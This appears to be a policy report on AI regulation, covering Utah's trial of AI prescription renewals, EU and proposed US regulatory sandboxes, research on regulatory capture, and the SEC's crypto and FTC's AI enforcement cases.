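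Outside security testers found that people who try to mislead the system might be able to exploit weaknesses in it. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from renewing controlled substances. Excluding those drugs also removes much of the incentive to attack the system, though a patient could still lie to get a medicine that is unsafe for her.

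Sixteen days after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill, with any worrying answer sent to a doctor. These patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor at about 90 days. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the trial. It has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine.

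In the memo, the office also considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical records. It decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share them or have a free video appointment, and record patients' reasons for declining. A strict requirement could exclude many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. The office noted that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's approval. But it conceded that pharmacists often know the patient, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

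### Where the waiver stops

Utah can't waive federal law. Software that helps treat patients can count as a medical device, and some devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA has declined to comment on the trial, saying it is outside the agency's remit, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

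Doctronic's executives argue that their software practises medicine, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The company is therefore relying on the FDA's restraint without even a no-action letter, and new leaders at the agency could decide to intervene.

Federal drug law also requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug. Utah deals with this by putting a licensed doctor's name on every renewal. This arrangement is convincing while that doctor or a colleague checks the order, but less convincing once the software sends it alone. Public Citizen (2026) supported the medical board's call for a suspension and wanted the state to review whether the system is legal.

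The agreement leaves patients' right to sue intact, but Doctronic wrote in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had upheld the cap, a patient who paid $4 for a renewal that caused serious bleeding could have been limited to $200 in damages.

In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list new liability terms among the changes to the trial, and its FAQ now states that participants can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Default terms like the original ones are easy to change early, and the office could have caught the problem even sooner by reading them before it signed.

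Patients would still face uncertainty in court. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind the software would be too (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and the office now requires participants to have such cover or self-insure. Insurance helps an injured patient collect compensation, but she first has to establish who is liable.

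TechTarget reports that Mello also warns of "scope creep", where a company changes its software after approval with less scrutiny. The agreement lets Doctronic keep improving its system and does not appear to require new tests after an update. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The 91% agreement rate would then apply to an older, more cautious version. By contrast, Upstart had to tell the CFPB before adding new variables to its model.

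### Whether the terms have spread

Utah itself reused the terms in April, when it approved a trial by Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. Doctors review the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, as in Doctronic's agreement, but Legion has to reach agreement rates above 98% and then 99%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fail this test. The office clearly learned from its first agreement and should now hold Doctronic to the same standard.

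A third company, August AI, has a refill trial. Nolla Health goes further, with software that can diagnose mild acne and recommend treatment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's programme. The office had about 40 more proposals to assess when it briefed the medical board.

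No other state and no federal agency appears to have adopted Utah's review stages or reporting duties for prescriptions. However, Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Some members of Congress have proposed federal waivers for AI.

Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa prefer permanent licences. Their bills would require audits and license AI systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that other states are instead writing laws to reserve professional licences for humans.

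Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, also favours licensing, with common standards that an AI system must meet before it practises. He calls the trial a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026). Utah has not ruled out licensing. Its slides for the medical board list an AI licence among four possible long-term models. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the system first, and the system would then complete a "digital residency" under state supervision.

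## Sandboxes in legislation and the risk of regulatory capture

Utah negotiates the terms of each AI trial with the company that wants it. EU legislators have written the main terms of AI sandboxes into a statute, and US Senator Ted Cruz has proposed one for waivers of federal rules. Officials can't quietly drop a safeguard that legislators have put into law, but they can't easily fix a bad term either. Companies also lobby legislators as well as regulators.

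### What the EU's AI Act offers

Articles 57 and 58 of the Act require each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it can share with other states. A company developing an AI system agrees a plan with the national authority, then trains and tests the system under supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that its system complies with the Act.

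According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, the Act protects participants from fines only if they keep to the agreed plan and follow guidance in good faith, and it doesn't protect them from third-party claims. If another regulator, such as the data protection authority, actively supervises the test and gives guidance on its own law, it can't fine participants under that law either, but regulators that take no part keep all their powers.

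Suppose a start-up tests an agent that screens loan applications, and the agent wrongly rejects 40 people because it misreads foreign payslips. If the start-up followed the AI authority's guidance, the authority can't fine it. The applicants can still sue under whatever liability law applies, and the financial regulator can still act unless it joined the supervision. A start-up therefore has good reason to involve every relevant regulator from the beginning, which also gives each of them a chance to spot problems.

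Any company that meets "transparent and fair" criteria can enter a sandbox, and authorities must decide on its application within three months, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. Small firms generally take part for free. Draft rules on which the Commission consulted until December 2025 would also give them priority and let authorities charge larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025).

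### One working sandbox and a later deadline

A year before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, only Spain had a working sandbox. Five states were building theirs, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans, according to parliamentary research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox has accepted 12 high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It was still the only one in May 2026, though other states may have opened theirs since.

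On 29 June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to a postponement. The new deadline is 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 instead. This may be a mistake, because the page gives the same date for the start of the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems.

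If the August deadline is correct, the sandboxes could still open too late to help many companies prepare. A company that applied on the deadline might wait until November for a decision, and the high-risk rules would apply a month later. In the UK's financial sandbox, a test alone usually takes about six months.

Many national authorities also lack staff with the right skills. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that if national authorities interpret the Act differently, companies could choose whichever sandbox gives the easiest guidance, then sell the product across the EU. She wants the Commission and the European AI Board, where member states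 coordinate, to set common rules. But common rules won't ensure that companies join, because participation is voluntary and companies may decide that the protection from fines isn't worth the effort.

On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general. It says countries should set clear conditions on who can enter, who is liable and how a product reaches the market after testing, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Countries should also have procedures to stop harmful experiments, and they can agree to run cross-border sandboxes and divide responsibility for them. The recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results.

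The recommendation took less than three months from the Commission's proposal, partly because it is not binding. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the Commission designed it for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. It therefore does little to speed up the AI Act's own sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, is more hopeful and sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The guidance on results could be the recommendation's most useful part, since the UK's sandbox ran for ten years without publishing customers' losses.

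### What the SANDBOX Act would allow

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let companies apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for a waiver of federal rules that affect an AI product. Senator Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill on 10 September 2025. It covers agencies' rules and guidance but not statutes, and it includes the rules of independent agencies such as the SEC.

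Suppose a broker wants to offer an agent that recommends trades without complying with Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule on recommendations to retail customers. The broker sends OSTP an application that lists the rule, the risks and the expected benefits. OSTP has 14 days to pass it to the SEC, which has 90 days to approve or deny it and can ask for 30 more days. If the SEC misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that the SEC does not object.

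If the SEC refuses, the broker can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide and can overrule the SEC. The waiver takes effect once the broker signs an agreement on how it will reduce the risks. OSTP has 45 days to supply the agreement. The process could take about five months, or eight with an extension and an appeal, which is much faster than changing the rule.

The director could also apply for waivers on OSTP's own initiative. If an agency refused such a request, OSTP could decide its own appeal, as Lawfare points out. Any company could then apply to use the waiver, so the programme would look more like a suspension of the rule for everyone who signs up than like a trial.

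A waiver would last two years, with up to four renewals of two years each. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to fix the breach. A company could therefore operate under a waiver for ten years, and the programme would end after twelve.

The bill includes better reporting terms than the Phantom letter. Three times in each initial term, companies would report how many consumers took part, what went wrong and how they repaired any harm. They would also have to report certain harms within 72 hours and tell consumers that the product was being tested. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for damages. The bill also lists agencies' decisions and renewals as actions that courts can review, so opponents would have a clearer way to challenge them in court than they have with a no-action letter.

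These protections depend on definitions that fit AI agents poorly. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". If a broker's agent lost a customer $2,000 on mistaken trades, it arguably would not have caused physical harm. Unless the mistake also counted as a health risk or an unfair or deceptive practice, the company might not have to report it within 72 hours. The bill's list of risks also omits discrimination, the main worry about Upstart.

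Each year the director would also recommend rules for Congress to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could use a fast procedure for these, with two hours of debate in the House. The director's message would also list rules to repeal "for any reason". It is unclear whether Congress could use the fast procedure for rules that nobody had tested.

Supporters argue that clear waivers would reduce uncertainty. The chip designer Arm praised the SANDBOX Act's "transparent waiver process" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements. The consumer group NCLC joined a letter opposing waivers that could last a decade. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) describes the bill as a tool for broad deregulation. The repeal procedure supports that criticism, because a trial designed for learning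 would also identify rules that need to be stricter.

The bill was still in Cruz's committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th)*, and does not appear to have moved since. Senators included a narrower scheme for finance, AI Innovation Labs, in the CLARITY Act, a crypto regulation bill. In August, 78 civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove it, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The Act failed to advance in September, so Congress has created neither programme.

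### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, because it can keep out competitors. A company may gain enough from a favourable rule to pay for lobbyists, while the rule costs each customer too little to be worth fighting.

Influence alone does not prove capture, since companies sometimes ask for changes that are good for everyone. Carpenter and Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), say a critic should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry caused the shift. By that standard, the Upstart letter is not a proven case of capture, because although the company benefited, nobody has shown that borrowers were worse off overall.

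Nobody appears to have run this test on an AI sandbox. The closest evidence comes from other programmes in which officials grant exemptions or rely on companies' reports.

### How companies could gain too much influence

Officials choose who gets relief, so well-connected companies may do better than their rivals. Fotak, Lee and colleagues tested this in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, using 7,015 applications for exemptions from US tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved about 15%. Substantially larger past donations to Republicans, the governing party at the time, raised a company's chance of approval by about four percentage points. Donations to Democrats lowered it by more than three points, which the advantages of being large and having good lawyers wouldn't explain. These results are worrying for the SANDBOX Act, because a White House official would make the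 final decision.

Regulators also depend on companies for information. Upstart built both models behind its results, and Doctronic employed the doctors who reviewed its software. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on a similar conflict of interest in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

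The researchers and the state regulator chose half of the eligible factories at random. For these factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment is strong evidence that who pays the tester affects the results, although an AI company's tests are harder to re-measure than smoke from a chimney.

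Officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it. Sandbox staff have this incentive because they spend months with a small group of firms that value their expertise. The evidence on whether officials act on it is mixed. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skills, though the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers in Washington.

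Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found the opposite for US patent examiners, who granted more patents to the companies that later hired them. A sandbox official's job seems closer to an examiner's than to a trial lawyer's. Officials and examiners both decide on individual applications largely out of public view, and approving a company's application is an easier way to please a future employer than winning a case against it.

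Agencies also want their programmes to succeed, even when their staff are not seeking jobs at the firms they regulate. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same US banks, under the same rules, as they took turns examining them on a fixed rotation. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The researchers attributed the states' leniency largely to concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. They found no support for the idea that supervisors were seeking jobs at the banks.

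A sandbox office can face similar pressure, because a government that opens one to attract AI companies won't be pleased if the office closes their trials. The SANDBOX Act would make this worse, since its stated purposes are to encourage AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and do not include learning whether a rule protects people.

### When temporary relief stays in place

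Companies that have built a product around a waiver will lobby to keep it. Special terms can last for years, as they did for Canada's crypto platforms and PredictIt.

The CFTC staff's relief for foreign swap dealers lasted far longer than planned. In November 2013, staff told these dealers that certain trading rules applied to deals arranged by employees in the United States. Less than two weeks later, staff granted relief from those rules until January 2014. They kept extending it, and in 2017 they dropped the end date and let the relief last until the Commission acted. This may have been a reasonable response to an unclear rule, but it gave the dealers years of relief through a series of staff letters, without the public comment that a formal change would have required.

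SEC staff did let a no-action letter expire in July 2023, despite the industry's objections. The letter, issued in 2017, allowed US brokers to accept separate payments for research from fund managers covered by new European rules without registering as investment advisers. Staff extended it once, then announced about a year before it expired that they would not extend it again. An end date can therefore work if officials are willing to enforce it and give companies time to adapt.

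Statistical research on no-action relief is scarce, and much of it concerns a different kind of letter, in which SEC staff let a company leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot at its annual meeting. Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi (2021) found that share prices tended to rise when staff sided with the company, which suggests that investors were glad to avoid some proposals. This is evidence that relief can benefit shareholders as well as the managers who ask for it, but it provides little evidence about the effects on customers. To measure those effects for letters like Phantom's or Upstart's, a researcher would need to compare customers of companies with relief to similar customers of companies without it.

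### Industry also dominates formal rulemaking

Formal rulemaking may be no better than informal instruments at resisting business influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Businesses submitted 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not appear to do so for other groups.

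Industry exerts much of its influence before the public comment period. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 US rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Industry then submitted 81% of the public comments. Companies often know more about their own factories than regulators do, so some of this contact may have made the rules more accurate.

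These studies weaken the case for using rulemaking to prevent capture. But notice-and-comment rulemaking leaves a public record of proposals, comments and the agency's replies, which Yackee and Yackee used to trace what changed. A critic of a sandbox may not have access to the participating firm's application, the applications the regulator refused or the test results.

Sandboxes can also work against capture if they help new companies challenge established ones. Small and young firms had the largest funding gains from the UK sandbox, and free entry to the EU's sandboxes could help similar companies. The SANDBOX Act gives small firms no such preference. A two-person start-up would have to identify every rule it wanted waived and every agency that might have jurisdiction, although it could ask OSTP for help. A large AI company already has lawyers who can do this. The bill would help small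 firms more if they could sign up to a waiver that a larger company had already won. As written, it would allow this only for waivers that OSTP itself requested.

### Which safeguards would help

Publishing the terms of relief is easy and exposes favouritism, since rivals can see what a company got and ask for the same. It does much less to correct one-sided information. For example, Upstart's letter was public, but its testing plan was not. Regulators should publish such plans too, apart from details that would reveal trade secrets or help a company cheat.

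Open entry also reduces favouritism, but only if the authority can supervise every company that qualifies. If 60 companies meet the criteria and the authority can supervise 12, fair criteria don't help much. The authority could draw lots among the 60, which would stop officials from choosing favourites. The companies not drawn would also form the fair comparison group that the UK sandbox lacks. Admitting all 60 is less attractive, because the authority could no longer watch each company closely and would have no comparison group.

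Exit reports can counter the pressure to show successes if people outside the agency can read them. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. A company whose agent made many mistakes would have a reason to refuse. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that include incidents and lessons, but these need not allow comparisons between companies. A state could make consent to publication a condition of entering the sandbox. CybeRights (2026) argues in a policy note that sandboxes will deliver the benefits expected of them only if authorities deliberately design them for learning. Publishing failures would be a good first step.

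Outside members help when they have independent information and some power. The AI Act encourages authorities to involve civil society and technical bodies. The SANDBOX Act would have agencies seek views from "the private sector and technical experts". It makes advisory boards optional and doesn't require a consumer representative. Utah's medical board showed what outsiders can add, but the state should have involved it before the trial began.

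A regulator could follow Gujarat's example for an AI agent that pays bills. Companies would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would assign a tester at random and have a second tester repeat a tenth of the work. This would cost more than reading a company's own report, so it makes most sense for agents that can do serious harm.

Expiry dates work best when relief ends unless someone justifies continuing it. The SANDBOX Act instead requires the director to renew a waiver unless something has changed or the company has broken the terms. Evidence of harm might count as a change, but legislators could make that explicit. They could also require the agency to publish results before each renewal and let the agency that wrote the rule refuse renewal. The company would still need a wind-down period so that customers didn't suddenly lose access to an agent.

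None of these measures stops an official from favouring a future employer. Banning officials from joining a sandbox participant for a year or two after they leave the agency would help, but it could also deter the AI specialists that regulators struggle to hire. An option less likely to deter them is to have someone outside the sandbox team approve each admission and renewal, so that no official acting alone can favour a company.

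## Regulation by enforcement: crypto firms and AI companies

Instead of negotiating terms with companies or stating rules first, a regulator can make policy by bringing cases under general laws. This is called regulation by enforcement. The SEC used it on crypto firms from 2017 until early 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, uses it on companies that sell or deploy AI.

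### Why an agency might sue first

An agency that sues relies on an existing statute, so it needs neither new powers nor the company's cooperation. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court let agencies choose between making general rules and deciding individual cases, because some problems are too new or too varied for a general rule. If the agency's legal theory is wrong, a judge can reject it before it binds a whole industry. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct, and case-by-case policy partly meets that standard.

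Enforcement cases can also create lasting law. The SEC sued the Howey company, which sold strips of Florida orange grove along with contracts to tend them. The Supreme Court held in 1946 that buyers had made an "investment contract", and so bought a security, because they put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's work. Courts still use this test. Insider trading law also grew mainly out of cases, as Brummer, Yadav and Zaring (2024) explain in *Regulation by Enforcement*.

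Some legal scholars see advantages in regulation by enforcement. Tim Wu argued in 2011 that agencies can sensibly use threats of action in fast-changing industries. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found in 2014 that companies study the FTC's privacy settlements much as lawyers study court rulings. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, rejected the label, saying, "I just call it 'enforcement.'"

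Enforcement is most convincing against fraud, because firms don't need a crypto rule to know that fraud is illegal. Terraform Labs sold a crypto token that was supposed to stay worth a dollar. When the token and its sister coin collapsed in May 2022, about $40 billion of market value disappeared. A jury found the company liable for fraud in 2024, and it agreed to pay about $4.5 billion, although it was bankrupt and investors could expect much less.

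### What critics object to

The oldest objection to regulation by enforcement is that companies learn the rule only when the agency accuses them of breaking it. Roberta Karmel, a former SEC commissioner, argued in 1982 that the agency was using prosecutions to expand its jurisdiction and that rules were more predictable. Harvey Pitt, who later chaired the SEC, and Karen Shapiro wrote in 1990 that due process requires telling people what is prohibited before punishing them.

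Lawsuits also give an agency less information than rulemaking does. The evidence has to concern the defendant's conduct, and the agency doesn't have to compare costs and benefits or answer outsiders' briefs as it would answer comments on a proposed rule.

The agency also chooses whom to sue. In 2022 the SEC accused a former manager at the crypto exchange Coinbase and two other people of insider trading, and alleged that nine of the tokens they traded were securities. It didn't sue the tokens' issuers or Coinbase, which had the money and motive to contest that claim. Two defendants settled. A judge accepted the SEC's view of the tokens in a default judgment against the third, who never appeared.

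Even a weak case can change an industry because, as Brummer and colleagues point out, an exchange may stop listing a token as soon as the SEC calls it a security, whether or not a court later agrees. The law professor Yuliya Guseva argues in Oxford Law Blogs (2021) that the SEC's campaign left investors with inadequate disclosure and that the agency needed a formal rule. The Regulatory Review's *When Securities Enforcement Hurts the Securities Market* summarises her concern as less information for investors, which is the opposite of what securities law is for.

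New leaders can reverse an enforcement policy without repealing anything. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (2018) describes how a president can weaken a law by having agencies enforce it less, which is much easier than passing a new statute. Courts rarely review that choice.

Brummer and colleagues don't take a side, but they advise agencies to state their expectations first, if only in staff guidance or no-action letters, and to treat novel lawsuits as a last resort. An agency that does sue should do so early, before an industry has grown around the disputed practice. The SEC's record on crypto is a good test of this advice.

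### The SEC's crypto campaign

The SEC began with a warning in July 2017, when it published a report on the DAO, an online investment scheme that gave buyers of its tokens votes and a share of any profits. The SEC explained that these tokens met the Howey test and that other digital assets might too, as the appeals judge Ambro (2025) recounts in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. It didn't charge the organisers. In 2019 its staff published a list of factors for companies to consider.

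Neither document was clear about tokens that were less like shares. Filecoin, for example, entitles its holder to rent storage space on other people's hard drives, but some people buy it hoping the price will rise.

The SEC brought more cases instead. It had filed about 140 crypto actions by mid-2023, around 30% of them since late 2021, according to figures that Brummer and colleagues cite. In 2022 it nearly doubled its crypto enforcement unit to 50 positions. After the exchange FTX collapsed that November, the agency turned to other exchanges, and in June 2023 it sued Binance and Coinbase on consecutive days.

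The SEC called six tokens securities in its Coinbase complaint but left them out of its Binance complaint, although Binance listed them too. It did the reverse with three others. The SEC noted in both complaints that its lists were only examples, but a smaller exchange would have had trouble using them to decide which tokens to remove. Binance and Coinbase were also large companies by then, so the SEC had missed the early stage when a case would have caused the least disruption.

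### Ripple, from complaint to end

The SEC sued Ripple Labs in December 2020, alleging that it had raised more than $1.3 billion by selling a token called XRP without registering it. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions were unregistered securities sales, because those buyers knew they were funding Ripple and expected its work to raise the price. The judge found that Ripple's sales on exchanges were not securities sales, because buyers there couldn't tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller.

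Eighteen days later, another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in the Terraform case. Trial judges don't bind each other, so token companies now had two conflicting rulings.

In August 2024 the judge ordered Ripple to pay $125 million, far below the nearly $2 billion the SEC had sought, and barred it from further violations. Both sides appealed. An appeals court could have settled the conflict, but the SEC's leadership changed in January 2025. That May the SEC and Ripple jointly asked the judge to cut the penalty to $50 million and lift the ban. She refused, and refused again in June. In August 2025 both sides dropped their appeals.

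The case lasted four years and seven months and produced no appeals ruling. Both parties tried to soften the judgment and failed. As critics say, enforcement is easy to reverse when a case is pending or settled, but it is much harder to reverse after a final judgment.

### Coinbase asks for rules

In July 2022, almost a year before the SEC sued it, Coinbase petitioned the agency to write rules on when digital assets are securities and how companies could comply. It argued that existing rules were unworkable for crypto. For instance, brokers must keep "physical possession or control" of customers' securities, but a token exists only as an entry on a blockchain.

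When the SEC had not answered its petition after nine months, Coinbase asked the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, to order the agency to respond. The SEC refused the petition in December 2023 and gave its reasons in a single paragraph. It said that it disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable, that it had other priorities, and that it might learn more from its current work.

In January 2025 three judges unanimously found this explanation inadequate. Ambro wrote that any of the three reasons could have been enough, but the SEC had to explain them. The court sent the decision back to the agency and declined to order it to write rules. Courts order an agency to write rules only in extreme cases, such as when the workplace safety agency had spent almost ten years without finishing a rule to lower its exposure limit for a cancer-causing chemical. A consumer group that petitions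 for rules on AI agents should therefore expect, at best, that the agency will explain its refusal better.

The court also held that Coinbase couldn't use its complaint about fair notice to force the SEC to write rules, though a company can raise lack of notice as a defence when the agency sues it. In any case, the DAO Report had given general notice that some digital assets could be securities, and individual officials' remarks didn't count as the SEC's position.

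Judge Bibas agreed with the result but wrote separately to criticise the SEC's approach. Coinbase screened each token with a questionnaire based on the Howey test, and the SEC had cited the questionnaire as evidence that the company knew the law. If that was the reward for trying to comply, he asked, "why try at all?" He thought courts should bar penalties that a company could not reasonably have foreseen. He added that the SEC might not need a rule to fix the problem, because it could state its position clearly. This is a good argument for interpretive guidance, which could have given companies notice years earlier without preventing the SEC from suing those that ignored it.

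### How long usable terms took

The SEC still had no general rule on which crypto assets were securities when Gensler left, seven and a half years after the DAO Report, though it had tried to write some related rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The SEC Can Learn a Thing or Two from Europe* (2024) describes the agency's proposal to widen the definition of an exchange, which it published in 2022, reopened in 2023 and had not finished by August 2024. The SEC completed another rule in February 2024 that could have made some crypto traders register as dealers, but a Texas court struck it down that November.

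Other routes to legal clarity make useful comparisons.

| Route | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's case against Ripple | Complaint, December 2020 | Appeals dropped, August 2025 | 4 years 7 months |
| Coinbase's petition | July 2022 | Refusal sent back, January 2025 | 2 years 6 months |
| EU's law on crypto markets | Proposal, September 2020 | Full effect, December 2024 | 4 years 3 months |
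| SEC's rule on selective disclosure | Proposal, December 1999 | Adopted, August 2000 | 8 months |

The EU proposed its crypto law three months before the SEC sued Ripple, and the law took full effect seven months before the case ended. The law covers issuers, exchanges and custodians, whereas the case settled the status of Ripple's sales.

The selective disclosure rule is an even better comparison, because the SEC considered using lawsuits instead. In the 1990s some companies gave earnings news to favoured analysts before telling the public. Brummer and colleagues recount that the SEC could have brought test cases under insider trading law, but decided that a rule with public comment would be better targeted. The rule took eight months and is still in force. Selective disclosure was a much narrower problem than crypto, so this doesn't prove that the SEC could have dealt with crypto as quickly.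 But many questions about AI agents are similarly narrow, such as whether an order must include the customer's spending limit.

### The 2025 dismissals

The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase on 27 February 2025, six weeks after the Third Circuit's decision. It dropped cases against the exchange Kraken and the trading firm Cumberland in March, and against Binance in May. The agency said it dismissed the Coinbase case because it wanted to reform its approach to crypto, and that it had not reassessed the merits of its claims.

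The SEC's new leaders kept the fraud judgments but dropped the claims that exchanges should have registered, the claims that would have set policy. The SEC dismissed its claims against Coinbase "with prejudice", so no later chairman can bring the same claims over the same conduct. That is stronger protection than a no-action letter offers. CFTC staff can change or end Phantom's letter, for example, at any time if they give reasons.

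The Coinbase case produced one useful answer before it ended. In March 2024, the judge let most of the SEC's claims continue but dismissed the claim that Coinbase acted as a broker by offering a self-custodial wallet. The ruling took nine months and addressed much the same issue as the SEC staff's statement on wallet apps two years later. It doesn't bind other judges, so wallet makers still had reason to want the staff's statement.

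### The FTC's cases on AI

The FTC's main power is over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases as Operation AI Comply. Four concerned promises to customers. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and the company paid $193,000 to settle. The other three companies had promised large profits from online businesses supposedly powered by AI.

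The fifth case, against Rytr, was about what a product did. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed product review, including details the user had not supplied. The FTC said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Broadband Breakfast reports that the agency argued the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, they thought the FTC was wrong to hold Rytr liable for supplying a tool that others might misuse. The order, which CFO Dive dates to December 2024, banned the company from offering such a review-writing service.

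The FTC's order against Rytr lasted a year. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and the Rytr order was the first the agency set aside under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 that the facts in its complaint did not show a violation. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who dissented in 2024, was by then its chairman.

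The FTC now says it can't condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). That principle is reasonable for a general writing tool but less convincing for a feature that some customers used to write thousands of reviews. However, the FTC could have built a stronger case by tracing fake reviews to the shoppers they misled.

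No judge had ruled on Rytr's conduct, so the FTC commissioners could undo the order themselves once Rytr agreed. The Ripple judgment survived because a court had to approve any change. The FTC's rule on fake reviews, adopted in August 2024, also outlasted the Rytr order. All five commissioners, including the two who dissented on Rytr, voted for the rule about 22 months after the FTC first announced the idea. It covers AI-generated reviews and lets the FTC seek fines from businesses that buy or sell fake reviews.

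### Advertising and conduct

Later cases returned to advertising. In April 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which claimed its software could spot AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In testing, it was right 53% of the time. In August the agency sued Air AI over its promises about earnings and refunds. Air AI sold something close to an AI agent, conversational software that it promoted as a replacement for human sales staff. But the FTC challenged the company's claims to buyers, not how the software treated the people it called.

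*The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* (Nair, 2026) counts at least 13 FTC actions between September 2024 and August 2026, all concerning marketing. Nair is one of the AI writers at the news site Forkast, so the exact count is less reliable than the general focus on marketing, which fits all the cases above except Rytr.

Suppose a company advertises a shopping agent that "never goes over your limit", and the agent spends $400 when the customer's limit was $100. The FTC could challenge the advertisement as deceptive. If the company hadn't made that promise, the agency would probably have to prove that charging the customer was unfair. By statute, it would have to show a substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The company could reply that the customer had turned off purchase approvals.

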